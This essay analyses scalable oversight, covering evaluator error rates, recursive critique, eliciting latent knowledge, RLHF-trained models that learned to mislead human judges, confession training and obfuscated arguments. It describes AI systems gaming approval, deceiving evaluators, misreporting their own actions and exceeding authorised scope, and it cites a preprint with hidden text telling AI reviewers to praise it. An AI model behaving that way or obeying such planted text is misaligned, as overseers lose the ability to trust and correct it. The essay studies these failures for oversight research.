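Suppose an evaluator accepts only 1 in 10,000 wrong candidates, which would be excellent in most contexts. If a search tries a million candidates and nearly all of them are wrong, about 100 wrong ones will pass. If 10 right ones also pass, a randomly chosen accepted answer is wrong with probability 100/110, or about 91%.

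This figure is so bad because right answers are rare among the candidates, not because there are so many candidates. With ten million candidates of the same quality, about 1,000 wrong answers and 100 right ones would pass, and the proportion would stay the same. The table shows results for the same evaluator on questions that differ only in difficulty, assuming that it accepts every right answer.

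| Right candidates | Right answers accepted, out of a million candidates | Wrong answers accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 | 99% |

An evaluator whose error rate stays the same can thus seem reliable on easy questions and be almost useless on hard ones. To bring the 91% down to 9%, that rate would have to fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. People would need to test about 30,000 wrong answers and see no false acceptances just to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Those wrong answers would also have to resemble the ones the search produces.

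A second evaluator might help. It will probably catch all 100 wrong answers if it makes mistakes at the same rate as the first but independently, and none if it has the same blind spot. If the same writer, or two copies of one model, wrote both evaluators, the second will likely catch some of the 100 but not all.

The calculation also assumes that nobody is aiming for the evaluator's mistakes, but in a real search the answers are often selected to exploit them. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a human example, in which a preprint told AI reviewers to give it a favourable review. The instruction was hidden in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. Anyone who used an AI to choose among papers would risk selecting for this trick. Training a model on an evaluator's scores can also select for answers that exploit the evaluator's mistakes, even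 if nobody intends it.

### The gap in language models

Early work gave a qualified answer to how much better models are at judging answers than at producing them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found flaws they would otherwise have missed. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, but the measurements suggested that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their criticisms. This matters for oversight because people can use only the flaws that the model mentions.

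*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang, Eisenach and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference more directly. A model generated answers, judged them itself, and kept or gave more weight to those it rated well. The generation-verification gap is the improvement from this filtering. If a model is right 40% of the time, and 55% of the answers it keeps are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. A version of the gap grew with training compute, but it was close to zero on some tasks. Filtering hardly helped with factual questions. With Sudoku, where checking a finished grid is far easier than filling one in, only the largest models benefited. A given model can therefore be bad at checking answers to a task even when checking them is easy in theory.

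In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked whether judging gets easier still at higher levels. In their experiments, a critique compares two answers to a question, a critique of a critique compares two critiques, and so on. They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees and gave them five tests of 64 multiple-choice questions. At every stage, the person had up to 20 minutes per question and finished by choosing an answer.

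Accuracy rose at each stage in all five tests. On school mathematics, for example, it was 66% for people answering alone, 83% for those comparing two answers and 91% for those comparing two critiques. However, the last person in this chain benefits from the work of four others, so a fairer comparison is with a majority vote of five people who answer separately.

| Test | One person answering | Majority of five people answering | One person comparing two critiques |
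|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 83.6% | 85.9% |

On every test, more than half of the improvement comes from having more people work on the question. For the figure puzzles, comparing critiques beats a simple vote by 1.6 percentage points, which is one question out of 64. The benefit is clearer in mathematics. The participants were also about as able as the people they were judging, and could solve a question again if they found the critiques unhelpful. This limits what the experiment can show about judges who couldn't have answered the questions themselves.

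The second set of experiments is closer to that case, because the same people judged two Qwen language models that outperformed them. On harder mathematics, people working alone got 43.8% right. They got 53.1% right when they compared two answers from the smaller model, which scored 46.1% on its own, and 68.8% when they compared two from the larger model, which scored 63.3%. On a test for English majors, people got 34.4% right alone, 59.4% with the smaller model (which scored 52.3%) and 67.2% with the larger model (which scored 65.6%).

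So people can improve on answers they couldn't have produced, contrary to the competence claim. But the improvement is modest, and on both tests it was smaller for the stronger model. Someone judging the larger model's English answers would have done almost as well by copying them.

The results at the higher levels are less encouraging than the paper's summary suggests. Wen and colleagues write that people consistently beat the AI's previous output, but people did worse in two of the twelve comparisons. In three of the four combinations of test and model, people also did worse at the third level of critique than at the second. The researchers removed every question that a model always got right or always got wrong, so these results don't cover questions on which the AI always fails.

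The models did worse when they had to judge themselves. On most of the datasets, they struggled to beat their first answers by critiquing them, and adding another level of critique seldom helped. A further test used questions that the model being tested, Gemma2 9B or Qwen2.5 14B, usually got wrong. On a benchmark of misleading questions, critiques raised Gemma's accuracy from 25% to 40%, but critiques of critiques lowered it to 35%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, neither model reached the 25% expected from random guessing at any stage.

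When one of the two answers supplied was right, Gemma's critiques ended with the right answer 42% of the time and Qwen's 56%. When both were wrong, Gemma's did so 14% of the time and Qwen's 1%. Qwen mostly repeated what it had read. Both models are small, date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best current ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what AIs can do now. But the scores do show that a model can generate plausible answers without being able to judge them.

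### One model writing the code and the tests

A more practical form of evaluator is the unit test used in programming, a short program that runs some code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For example, to test code that finds the middle value of a list, someone might supply 3, 1 and 2 and expect 2.

A unit test contains a direct answer, but only for one input. This makes it easier to write than the code, because the tester can choose a small case and work it out by hand. But a tester who misunderstands the task will write wrong answers into the tests. Suppose a model believes that the median of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 3, when it is 2.5. If the model writes both the code and the tests, the incorrect code will pass.

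Rewarding the model whenever its code passes its own tests would make this worse, because it could get full marks by writing tests that accept everything. Wang, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem when they trained one model to write both programs and tests. The model writes several of each for every task, and the trainers run every program against every test. They reward the model for programs that pass a separate set of tests that came with the task, and for tests that accept those programs and reject the ones that failed.

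Both skills improved, and the trainers needed the separate tests but not a correct program for each task. The training is therefore a fair small-scale version of recursive oversight, including its weak point. The model learns to write evaluators on tasks where people already have a trusted check, so we can't tell from this training whether its tests remain good on tasks without one.

### Where judging is no easier

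The competence claim is most convincing for plain facts. Someone who doesn't know the year of a treaty can judge a proposed year only by looking it up, and they could have answered the question the same way. An AI that doesn't know the year and can't look it up would be guessing both when it answers and when it evaluates an answer.

Judging an answer also takes the ability to give it in some skilled tasks, when people see only the result. Irving and colleagues observe that nobody can judge a Go move by AlphaZero, a superhuman game-playing program, unless they play about as well themselves. A novice can judge a finished game by counting the score, but this requires an opponent who can play the game out.

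Sometimes judging is harder than answering. Writing a program that never returns a negative number is easy, and program F does it in one line. But no algorithmic evaluator can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it meets that requirement. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops.

Barstad would make the builder supply the argument along with the program. For F, this replaces an impossible general problem with four easy steps. The approach works only when the builder has an argument that people or their predictors can follow. An AI may also be able to produce proofs much faster than anyone can read them. The October manuscripts took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result. According to Infobae, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague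 couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. If there is no formal proof and experts can't follow the written one, people would have to rely on an AI to judge it, and that AI may well need to be as capable as the one that wrote it.

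## What can be scored safely during training

An AI that can judge a hard proof may well be able to find one, so the competence half of premise 3 is true on some questions. Barstad's first reply addresses the honesty half. It concerns what people can score safely during gradient descent, and he left readers to fill in most of the argument.

The objection assumes people already have an AI they can trust. But they have to produce such an AI by training, and training can reward only what a person or a program can score. If they can score evaluators more reliably than direct answers, their confidence in an evaluator can come from how they scored it, whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it.

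### Which answers people can score

People can check some direct answers, such as the factors of a large number or the predicted result of a cheap and harmless experiment. Such questions are in the testable range, the inputs on which people can check an output safely and reliably. The objection is correct for these questions, because people can ask the AI directly and score its answers without needing an AI to write an evaluator.

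Graders can't check whether a chip is free of back doors, or whether a plan for controlling a superintelligence will still work in twenty years. They can still score answers to these questions, but the scores only reflect what the graders believe.

Other answers are unsafe to show to anyone, which is part of what Barstad means by "touching the lava". A proof that a reader could verify in an afternoon is still unsafe if the danger comes from reading the system's output for that long. If the proof is formal, a sealed computer can check it and report only whether it passed, so nobody has to read it.

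An answer can be both uncheckable and unsafe, and the questions for which people would most want a superintelligence are probably of this kind.

### A thousand questions

Suppose two AI models answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and reviewers give a point for every answer they think is right. The reviewers judge 900 of the questions correctly and are mistaken about the other 100. One model knows all the answers and gives them honestly, while the other gives whatever answer the reviewers will believe. If every question counts, the honest model scores 900 and the other scores 1,000, but if only the 900 questions the reviewers judge correctly count, both score 900.

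| Questions that count | Honest model | Model that gives what reviewers believe |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Only the 900 that reviewers judge correctly | 900 | 900 |
| Those 900, plus 5 misjudged questions included by accident | 900 | 905 |
| Those 900, plus 40 misjudged questions whose true answers people know by other means | 940 | 900 |

When all the questions count, training favours the second model by 100 points. Better reviewers would reduce this lead but not reverse it. If they judged 990 questions correctly, the second model would still be 10 points ahead.

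If the score counts only the 900 questions that the reviewers get right, the models tie, and training on that score favors neither. Even the tie requires people to know exactly which questions they can judge. If the score includes five of the others, the second model leads again.

The example also favors the honest model by assuming it never makes a mistake. A real AI might know more about its reviewers than about chip design. If it knew the truth on 880 of the 900 questions but could predict the reviewers' judgments on 890, it would score higher by predicting their judgments.

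When two models tie, something other than the score determines which one training produces, perhaps the starting weights, the order of the examples, or which of the two patterns the network can represent more easily. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* suggests that the AI will choose "for inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip a coin".

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard form of the problem. An AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people.

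Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast video still looks fine. But to forecast that video correctly, the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering. To get at this information, people train another part of the system, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

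People can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for them to judge, and two very different reporters do well on those. The **direct translator** translates what the predictor has represented about the diamond into human terms. The **human simulator** reports what a person would conclude from watching the video. The two agree on every case that people label correctly, but when a labeller makes a mistake, the simulator copies it and gets the better score. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a perfect fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

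The natural response is to look for labels that a simulator would get wrong. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the cases herself, since she knows what she did. The last row of the table covers these cases, 40 questions where people know the truth but the reviewers would have missed it. A model that copies the reviewers loses 40 points there.

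But another simulator could get all 940 by predicting what a viewer would conclude if he thought of every trick a person could have tried. It would still be wrong about tricks that depend on physics no person understands.

AI assistants could help people understand more and so label more cases. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that debate and similar methods work as well as anyone could hope, but still find a counterexample in which the reporter simulates the best-informed person those methods could produce. An AI that can explain everything the predictor has learned might also take far more computation to train than the predictor did, so people might never understand everything the predictor knows. Each stage of recursive oversight can therefore widen the range of cases people can test without giving them any reason to expect honesty outside it.

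Another way to break the tie is to penalise something other than wrong answers, such as complexity. A simulator has to contain a model of how a person reasons about the world, so this penalty ought to count against it. This may work while the predictor is small. But as the predictor grows, translating its concepts into human ones may become more complicated while the model of a person stays the same size, so the penalty could eventually favour the simulator.

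A penalty for computing time has a similar weakness, though Christiano and colleagues think it offers more hope, because the predictor has already computed much of what a translator needs, while a simulator must separately compute what a person would infer. It is unclear whether training would contain problems hard enough for this advantage to matter.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more as the predictor's internal state changes. A bad reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the video.

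None of this shows that an AI trained on easy questions will deceive people about hard ones. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so for them a counterexample only has to be possible. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy cases would keep translating honestly in hard ones. A contributor to the online discussion *Article review discovering latent knowledge burns ye et al* goes further, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computation inside the network led to the rewarded output, rather than choosing among finished models, so a flawed score need not produce a model that exploits the flaws.

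This point rules out the simple argument that a model must learn to exploit whatever mistakes its markers make. But to resist premise 3, Barstad needs only the weaker claim that a good score on checkable questions gives people too little reason to believe the model's answers to questions they can't check.

### When human approval was the score

Experiments have produced models that give reviewers what they will believe. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind the critique experiments, trained language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model imitates the approval of human markers. They then measured how often people could tell right outputs from wrong ones.

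In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers had reliable answers to the reading questions from people who worked without a time limit, and an average of 34 tests for each program. They could therefore measure approval and correctness separately.

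Thirty-five people judged the reading answers, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs. Each person had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program and earned more for correct judgements. They judged outputs for 250 questions in each task, without being told whether an output came from the model before or after training.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one with a reward learned from human judgements of similar arguments and the other with a reward learned from general preferences between chatbot answers. In all three set-ups, approval rose but correctness barely changed.

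| Training | Rise in approval, percentage points | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its later wrong outputs were more convincing than its earlier ones on the same questions. In the first row, people choosing between two options ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

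The trained reading model invented statistics, picked out misleading passages, and defended wrong answers more consistently than before. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so people had to rely on their own tests. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before training. But it passed every test the human judge wrote, which the pre-training program did not.

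The judges worked at least as hard on the later programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds instead of 540) and writing slightly more tests. When the researchers repeated the training with true correctness as the score, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was what the researchers rewarded, not reinforcement learning itself.

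The judges had three minutes, which was too short to check an argument against a whole 5,000-token passage that most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read. The programming reward was also crude, because it went to any program that passed the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule to imitate how their judges worked, and it agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63). The judges would probably have done better with more time or better training, but the set-up is a fair model of people who have to mark work that they can't fully check.

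The researchers also tried a detector trained on the network's internal activity, but it didn't help either. It scored 99.3%, on a measure where chance is 50%, at picking out bad outputs from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code. On the model trained for approval, it did little better than chance. A detector that works on deliberate sabotage may therefore miss misleading answers that training has produced by accident.

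Both models had about seven billion weights and were far weaker than those of 2026, but a similar pattern has since appeared in a much stronger model. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), researchers deliberately trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking on scores from a weaker model. The weaker model rated its answers as more and more accurate, while a stronger evaluator rated them as getting worse.

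### What people can score in an evaluator

When an AI writes an evaluator, people can score several of the evaluator's properties without knowing the answers to the hard questions they want to use it on.

People can score the score-function for contradictions. If AIs find high-scoring networks both for and against a claim, at least one of those networks has a false conclusion. People don't need to know which one, or to read either argument.

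People can score the evaluator for errors on claims that can be tested. For example, a builder might try to get a high score for an argument that a certain program returns 12, when running the program shows that it returns 7. People can create a vast number of these tests, because a computer can generate the programs and run them in isolation.

*What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?* describes a possible way to extend this range to abilities that are hard to test directly, such as interpreting what people mean by a vague description. People could devise a safe task that the AI would very probably fail if the ability were less reliable than claimed in the argument. For example, the task could use the ability many times in a row, so that small mistakes build up as in a game of telephone. If the ability works 99% of the time and the mistakes are independent, 100 uses will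 all succeed only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.99%, they will all succeed about 99% of the time. A harmless task can therefore separate two levels of reliability that look almost the same in a single trial, though it doesn't show that the ability works equally well on subjects outside the task.

People can also score the score-function on its length and on whether it obeys set limits, such as which forecasts of human judgement it may consult. A simple program can count its characters and check its operations against a permitted list. A score-function that gave every network zero would do well on all of these measures, so people would also have to reward it for accepting some answers.

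These tests are relatively safe because very little information has to leave the sealed computer. A person marking a score-function might see only a number and a report that a search found no contradiction, whereas marking a direct answer may require reading hundreds of pages. But the tests depend on the predictors, which people have to test separately.

### The same checks on direct answers

An objector can accept all this and still drop the evaluator, because direct answers can also contradict each other or contain testable errors. People could ask one copy of an AI whether a chip has a back door and another copy whether it is safe to build, and penalise them if their answers conflict. They could also mix in thousands of questions with known answers, so that the AI couldn't easily tell which ones counted. This is far simpler than Barstad's scheme, and it seems to score the same things.

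This rejoinder is stronger than anything in the original objection, and consistency alone doesn't defeat it, but a simple count shows a weakness. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions that people can't check, and none has any bearing on the others. All 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers are consistent, but only one is completely true.

Adding a question that combines two others doesn't rule out any of the 1,024 sets of answers. If people also ask whether the first two claims are both true, each set already determines the consistent answer to the new question. The extra question would catch a model that lies inconsistently, but not one that keeps its lies consistent.

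Linking a claim to something testable is more useful. If the third claim implies that a safe experiment will fail, running the experiment can settle the third question and remove half of the 1,024 sets. Real questions have many such links. For example, a false answer about a chip may imply things about physics, manufacturing and software that people can check. Barstad relies on these links to expose bad evaluators, but they also expose bad direct answers.

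Christiano and colleagues considered penalising a reporter for inconsistent answers across many situations, but concluded that a bad reporter could play the "look consistent game". They suspect that a cheating strategy always exists, since otherwise consistency checks would be enough to establish the truth. They also think the strategy might be easy to find, because it depends mainly on what people can check and much less on how complicated the predictor is. They describe this argument as far from conclusive, and say some consistency check might still make honesty easier than cheating.

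An evaluator that can see an argument's conclusion is no safer than the score-function that approved the faulty chip. It too could store any one of the 1,024 sets of answers and approve only arguments whose conclusions match that set.

The situation changes if the score-function can't see what an argument is about. Suppose it receives only a summary of each network, giving the number of steps, how they connect, and how confident reviewers are likely to be in each one. Write N for a network, f(N) for its summary and E for the score-function. Let N₁ argue that the chip is safe and N₂ that it isn't. Then

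if f(N₁) = f(N₂), then E(f(N₁)) = E(f(N₂)).

Two arguments with the same summary get the same score. If they reach contradictory conclusions and both pass, the search for contradictions will find them and the writer will lose points. If both fail, the writer hasn't promoted the conclusion it prefers. The score-function can favour "safe" only if the arguments for "safe" look different in the summary, and the writer's preference can't create that difference.

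A length limit similarly restricts what a score-function can store. To favour particular answers to 1,000 questions, it needs at least 1,000 bits, plus some way to recognise each question however a builder words it. A program of a few hundred characters is too short for that, though it might fit one or two favoured answers.

People can't put the same limits on an AI that answers questions directly, because it has to see the question to answer it and store a great deal of knowledge to answer well. So the asymmetry Barstad needs exists only for evaluators that can neither see nor store which conclusion they are favouring. Without such limits, the rejoinder succeeds, and so does the circularity objection.

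Even with those limits, the predictors have to read the steps. If one of them made its forecasts slightly more favourable whenever a step supported the chip, the summary would pass that bias on to an otherwise unbiased score-function.

Hiding the conclusion also doesn't protect people from their own mistakes. If reviewers find a false argument for "safe" more convincing than a true argument against it, the false one will have the better summary. A score-function could then be wrong even if it is short, blind to the subject and perfectly consistent. People would have deliberately built what the vault example calls a human simulator. To do better, the score-function has to pick out good human judgement.

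### Training for honesty directly

Asking an AI directly has also become more promising since Barstad wrote his reply. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method that gives a model a separate reason to report its own misconduct. After the model answers, it is asked for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

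A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), who explain the reasoning behind the method in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare it to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can turn itself in (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model keeps any reward it earned by cheating and earns more for admitting it.

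Suppose the judge catches a false confession with probability p and wrongly rejects a true one with probability q, and a confession earns one point if the judge accepts it. A true confession then earns 1 − q points on average and a false one earns 1 − p, so this scoring should favor honesty whenever p is greater than q. A mediocre judge might be good enough. If it catches 20% of false confessions and rejects 5% of true ones, honesty earns 0.95 and lying earns 0.80. If p and q are both zero, honesty and lying tie, as the two models did on the 900 questions.

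OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4% on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, where a false negative is a case in which the model breaks an instruction and then doesn't confess. If this is a share of all cases, the share of violations the model failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half of the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

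The experiment with the weak judge is more informative. The same weak model scored both the main answers and the confessions, so the model under training had the same opportunity to exploit it in both. The trained model learned to fool the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it confessed to nearly all of its violations. This is good evidence for asking directly, because training produced honest reports even though the judge was too weak to supervise the main task.

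It also counts against the part of premise 3 about honesty, because the same model, with the same judge, was honest in one output and misleading in the other, depending on how training had rewarded each.

According to OpenAI, a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a false one that gets past the judge. In one of its examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences with these numbers but didn't make them the right length, then admitted this in its confession. A judge can check that confession by counting the words.

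A commenter in the online discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* accepts that this is probably true today but doubts it will hold for much more capable systems. An AI might become good at predicting which false statements it can get away with. If it then reports that everything is fine, checking the report is as hard as checking the main answer. The commenter still expects confessions to be a powerful tool for early advanced systems, especially against flagrant cheating. In the calculation, p may be comfortably high for a false word count and close to zero for a well-hidden fault in a chip, so a capable AI could confess honestly to the first and lie about the second.

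Confessions also report whether the model followed its instructions, not whether its beliefs are true. OpenAI found that most failures to confess came from genuine confusion, for example when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. An honest model could report that it had done its best on the chip and still have missed the back door. People could ask a writer to confess any bias it had put into a score-function. This would take little effort and might catch some bad score-functions, but they would still need the other tests.

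These methods don't yet make the strongest models reliably honest. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests, the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had fallen short in staying within scope and in how it told users about its work.

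OpenAI designed confession training to reveal bad behaviour rather than prevent it, so this isn't clearly a failure of that training. It does show that a leading developer couldn't assume a model would report honestly, even about its own actions, which testers can check against a record. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will keep the same base model, look for the cause of the problems, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. For that, it will need a score that distinguishes accurate reports from those that only look accurate.

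## Telling good human judgements from bad ones

A score-function can pick out good human judgement only if there are regular conditions under which people judge well, and those conditions are simple enough to describe in a short program.

### When people are hard to fool

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, warned that human raters make predictable errors that one could describe briefly. Barstad mostly agrees, but he thinks people are also predictable when they get things right.

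He makes this point with a comparison to magicians. The number of possible tricks is huge, and even professionals sometimes fool one another, but the tricks rest on far fewer general techniques. A magician who knows the techniques could therefore stop most tricks with a few rules, such as requiring the performer to use someone else's cup and ball, or to work with one hand while cameras film him in slow motion.

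The comparison makes it plausible that good rules exist. It gives less reason to trust whoever writes them, because a magician who plans to perform later has a motive to leave a gap. In the discussion under johnswentworth's essay, a critic asked how a human could tell whether a superintelligence had stated the regularities accurately. Barstad answers that people should rely on the limits and tests they set for score-functions, rather than try to judge the regularities' accuracy by reading them.

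He suggests several signals that a score-function could use. Each has an obvious way to fail.

| Signal | How a score-function could use it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Who the reviewer is | Give more weight to people whom AIs find hard to convince of contradictory claims | Someone with a fixed false belief is also hard to convince of its opposite |
| Predicted confidence | Discount a step if reviewers would be unsure about it, or if the predictor is unsure of its forecast | Reviewers can be confident and wrong |
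| Form of the step | Accept only a few templates, and penalise vague terms or heavy demands on short-term memory | A step in a familiar form can contain a false assumption |
| Disagreement among reviewers who are hard to fool | Treat an unusual amount of disagreement as a warning | The change may be too small to measure |

Barstad illustrates the last signal with a step that 1% of the hard-to-fool reviewers reject, whereas fewer than 0.1% reject most steps. A predictor would need to be accurate to a fraction of a percentage point to detect this difference. It would also be difficult to test, because if the true rate of disagreement is 1%, about 37% of 100-reviewer panels will contain nobody who disagrees (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). A panel of 1,000 would be a much better test, but there may not be 1,000 people who are unusually hard to fool on the topic. Barstad acknowledges that relying on too small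 a group could make the predictors harder to test.

### Evidence from fact-checking

The signals are useful only if they pick out judgements that are more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the related idea that an AI's confidence can show when to rely on people instead.

They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and had skilled raters label each one accurate or inaccurate. They compared these labels with verdicts from an AI that could search the web and from people recruited online. The AI judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common result, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave that result.

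Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote among them 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority vote was more accurate than the AI.

| Sentences | AI | Majority of people |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| The 280 with low AI confidence | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| The other 1,638 (calculated from the rows above) | about 92% | about 82% |

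Using the human verdict for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, which is about 30 more correct verdicts. Human judgement therefore improved the results even though the AI was more accurate on average. People did worse on these sentences than on the others, but the AI did worse still. Low AI confidence was a sign that human judgement was good compared with the AI's, whereas Barstad needs signs that it is good enough to rely on.

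Jain and colleagues also chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the improvement, so the improvement might be smaller on new sentences.

Different groups of raters then saw different parts of the AI's work. On the 280 difficult sentences, individuals were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw the AI's search results and selected quotations. No other form of help produced a statistically significant improvement. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they did much better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and worse on those it had got wrong. One group saw the AI argue for both verdicts, as in a one-round debate, and did no better than people without help. Their version had about twice as much text as the next longest, so they may have ignored it.

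This supports Barstad's view that how an argument is presented affects how well people judge it. The quotations helped when the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3% without help) and did no measurable harm when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). A score-function could use a regularity like this without information on whether any particular sentence is true.

The regularity didn't last. With a majority vote of people who saw the quotations, the combined system reached 91.3%. Many of these people may have taken part before, and Jain and colleagues suggest that practice could explain some of the improvement. In a later round, individuals working without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. A score-function trained on the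 first round to predict which kind of presentation helps people would have been out of date by the last round.

The experiments provide less evidence about expertise, because the researchers selected people for general competence, not skill at checking facts. The effect of practice does suggest that it matters who the reviewer is. The researchers also didn't test whether the raters' confidence predicted their accuracy, which is closer to what Barstad would use.

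A harder problem is that nobody wrote the Gemini sentences to exploit these signals. A builder in Barstad's scheme would search for steps that the score-function rates as reliable, much as the models trained on human approval learned to make wrong answers more convincing.

Even the best of these results would not be accurate enough for a long argument. With the quotations, the majority was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences. If reviewers judged each of 20 steps with that accuracy and their mistakes were independent, they would get all 20 right only about 3% of the time (0.845²⁰ ≈ 0.03). Barstad's steps are meant to be much easier than these sentences. At 99% accuracy per step, reviewers would get all 20 right about 82% of the time.

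### Every step looks right and the conclusion is false

Even if reviewers judge every step as well as anyone could, the argument as a whole may still be wrong, because its author can spread a single flaw over so many steps that nobody can find it. Researchers call this the **obfuscated arguments problem**. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a prime number example from earlier work by Beth Barnes.

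A dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two very large primes. A fast procedure called the Miller–Rabin test can show that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't find the factors, and finding them would take far too long. The debater divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. Her opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. In an ordinary recursive debate he has to pick one to challenge, and he will almost certainly pick a true claim and lose.

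Suppose exactly one of 100 intervals contains a factor, and each is equally likely to be the one. For each interval, a careful reviewer would give the claim that it contains no factor a 0.99 chance of being true. These judgements are as good as they can be, since 99 of the 100 claims are true. The score-function that approved program F gives a network the score of its weakest step, so it would give this network 0.99 and pass it, although the conclusion that no interval contains a factor is certainly false.

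Multiplying the 100 values together gives about 0.37, which is low enough to reject the argument but still far too high, because multiplying treats the possible errors as independent when there is always exactly one. A score-function that only picks out good judgements of single steps will therefore miss the problem. It must also account for how the steps' errors are related, the part of the scoring that Barstad left vague.

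The problem isn't confined to theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments also arose naturally in Barnes's practical work on debate.

Ought, a research non-profit, tested a related concern, that people may be unable to solve a problem together if each sees only a small part of it. In one experiment, programmers each worked on a problem for a few minutes before passing it to the next person, and the results were poor. johnswentworth has used this result as evidence against dividing up alignment work.

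Barstad wrote that the result didn't surprise him, but that better results wouldn't have surprised him either. He expects some steps, even small ones, to take a reviewer 30 to 60 minutes, much of it spent understanding the terms. He doesn't mind if checking a program this way takes far more work than writing it, because predictors would do nearly all the reviewing. He also needs only a small fraction of possible arguments to survive the division into steps, provided the builder can find one that does.

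The relay is weak evidence against his scheme, because the programmers had to find a solution and his reviewers only have to check one. But his reply doesn't address obfuscation. Extra time won't help a reviewer who has already judged a step as well as anyone can, and a builder may find an obfuscated argument even when it can't find an honest one.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

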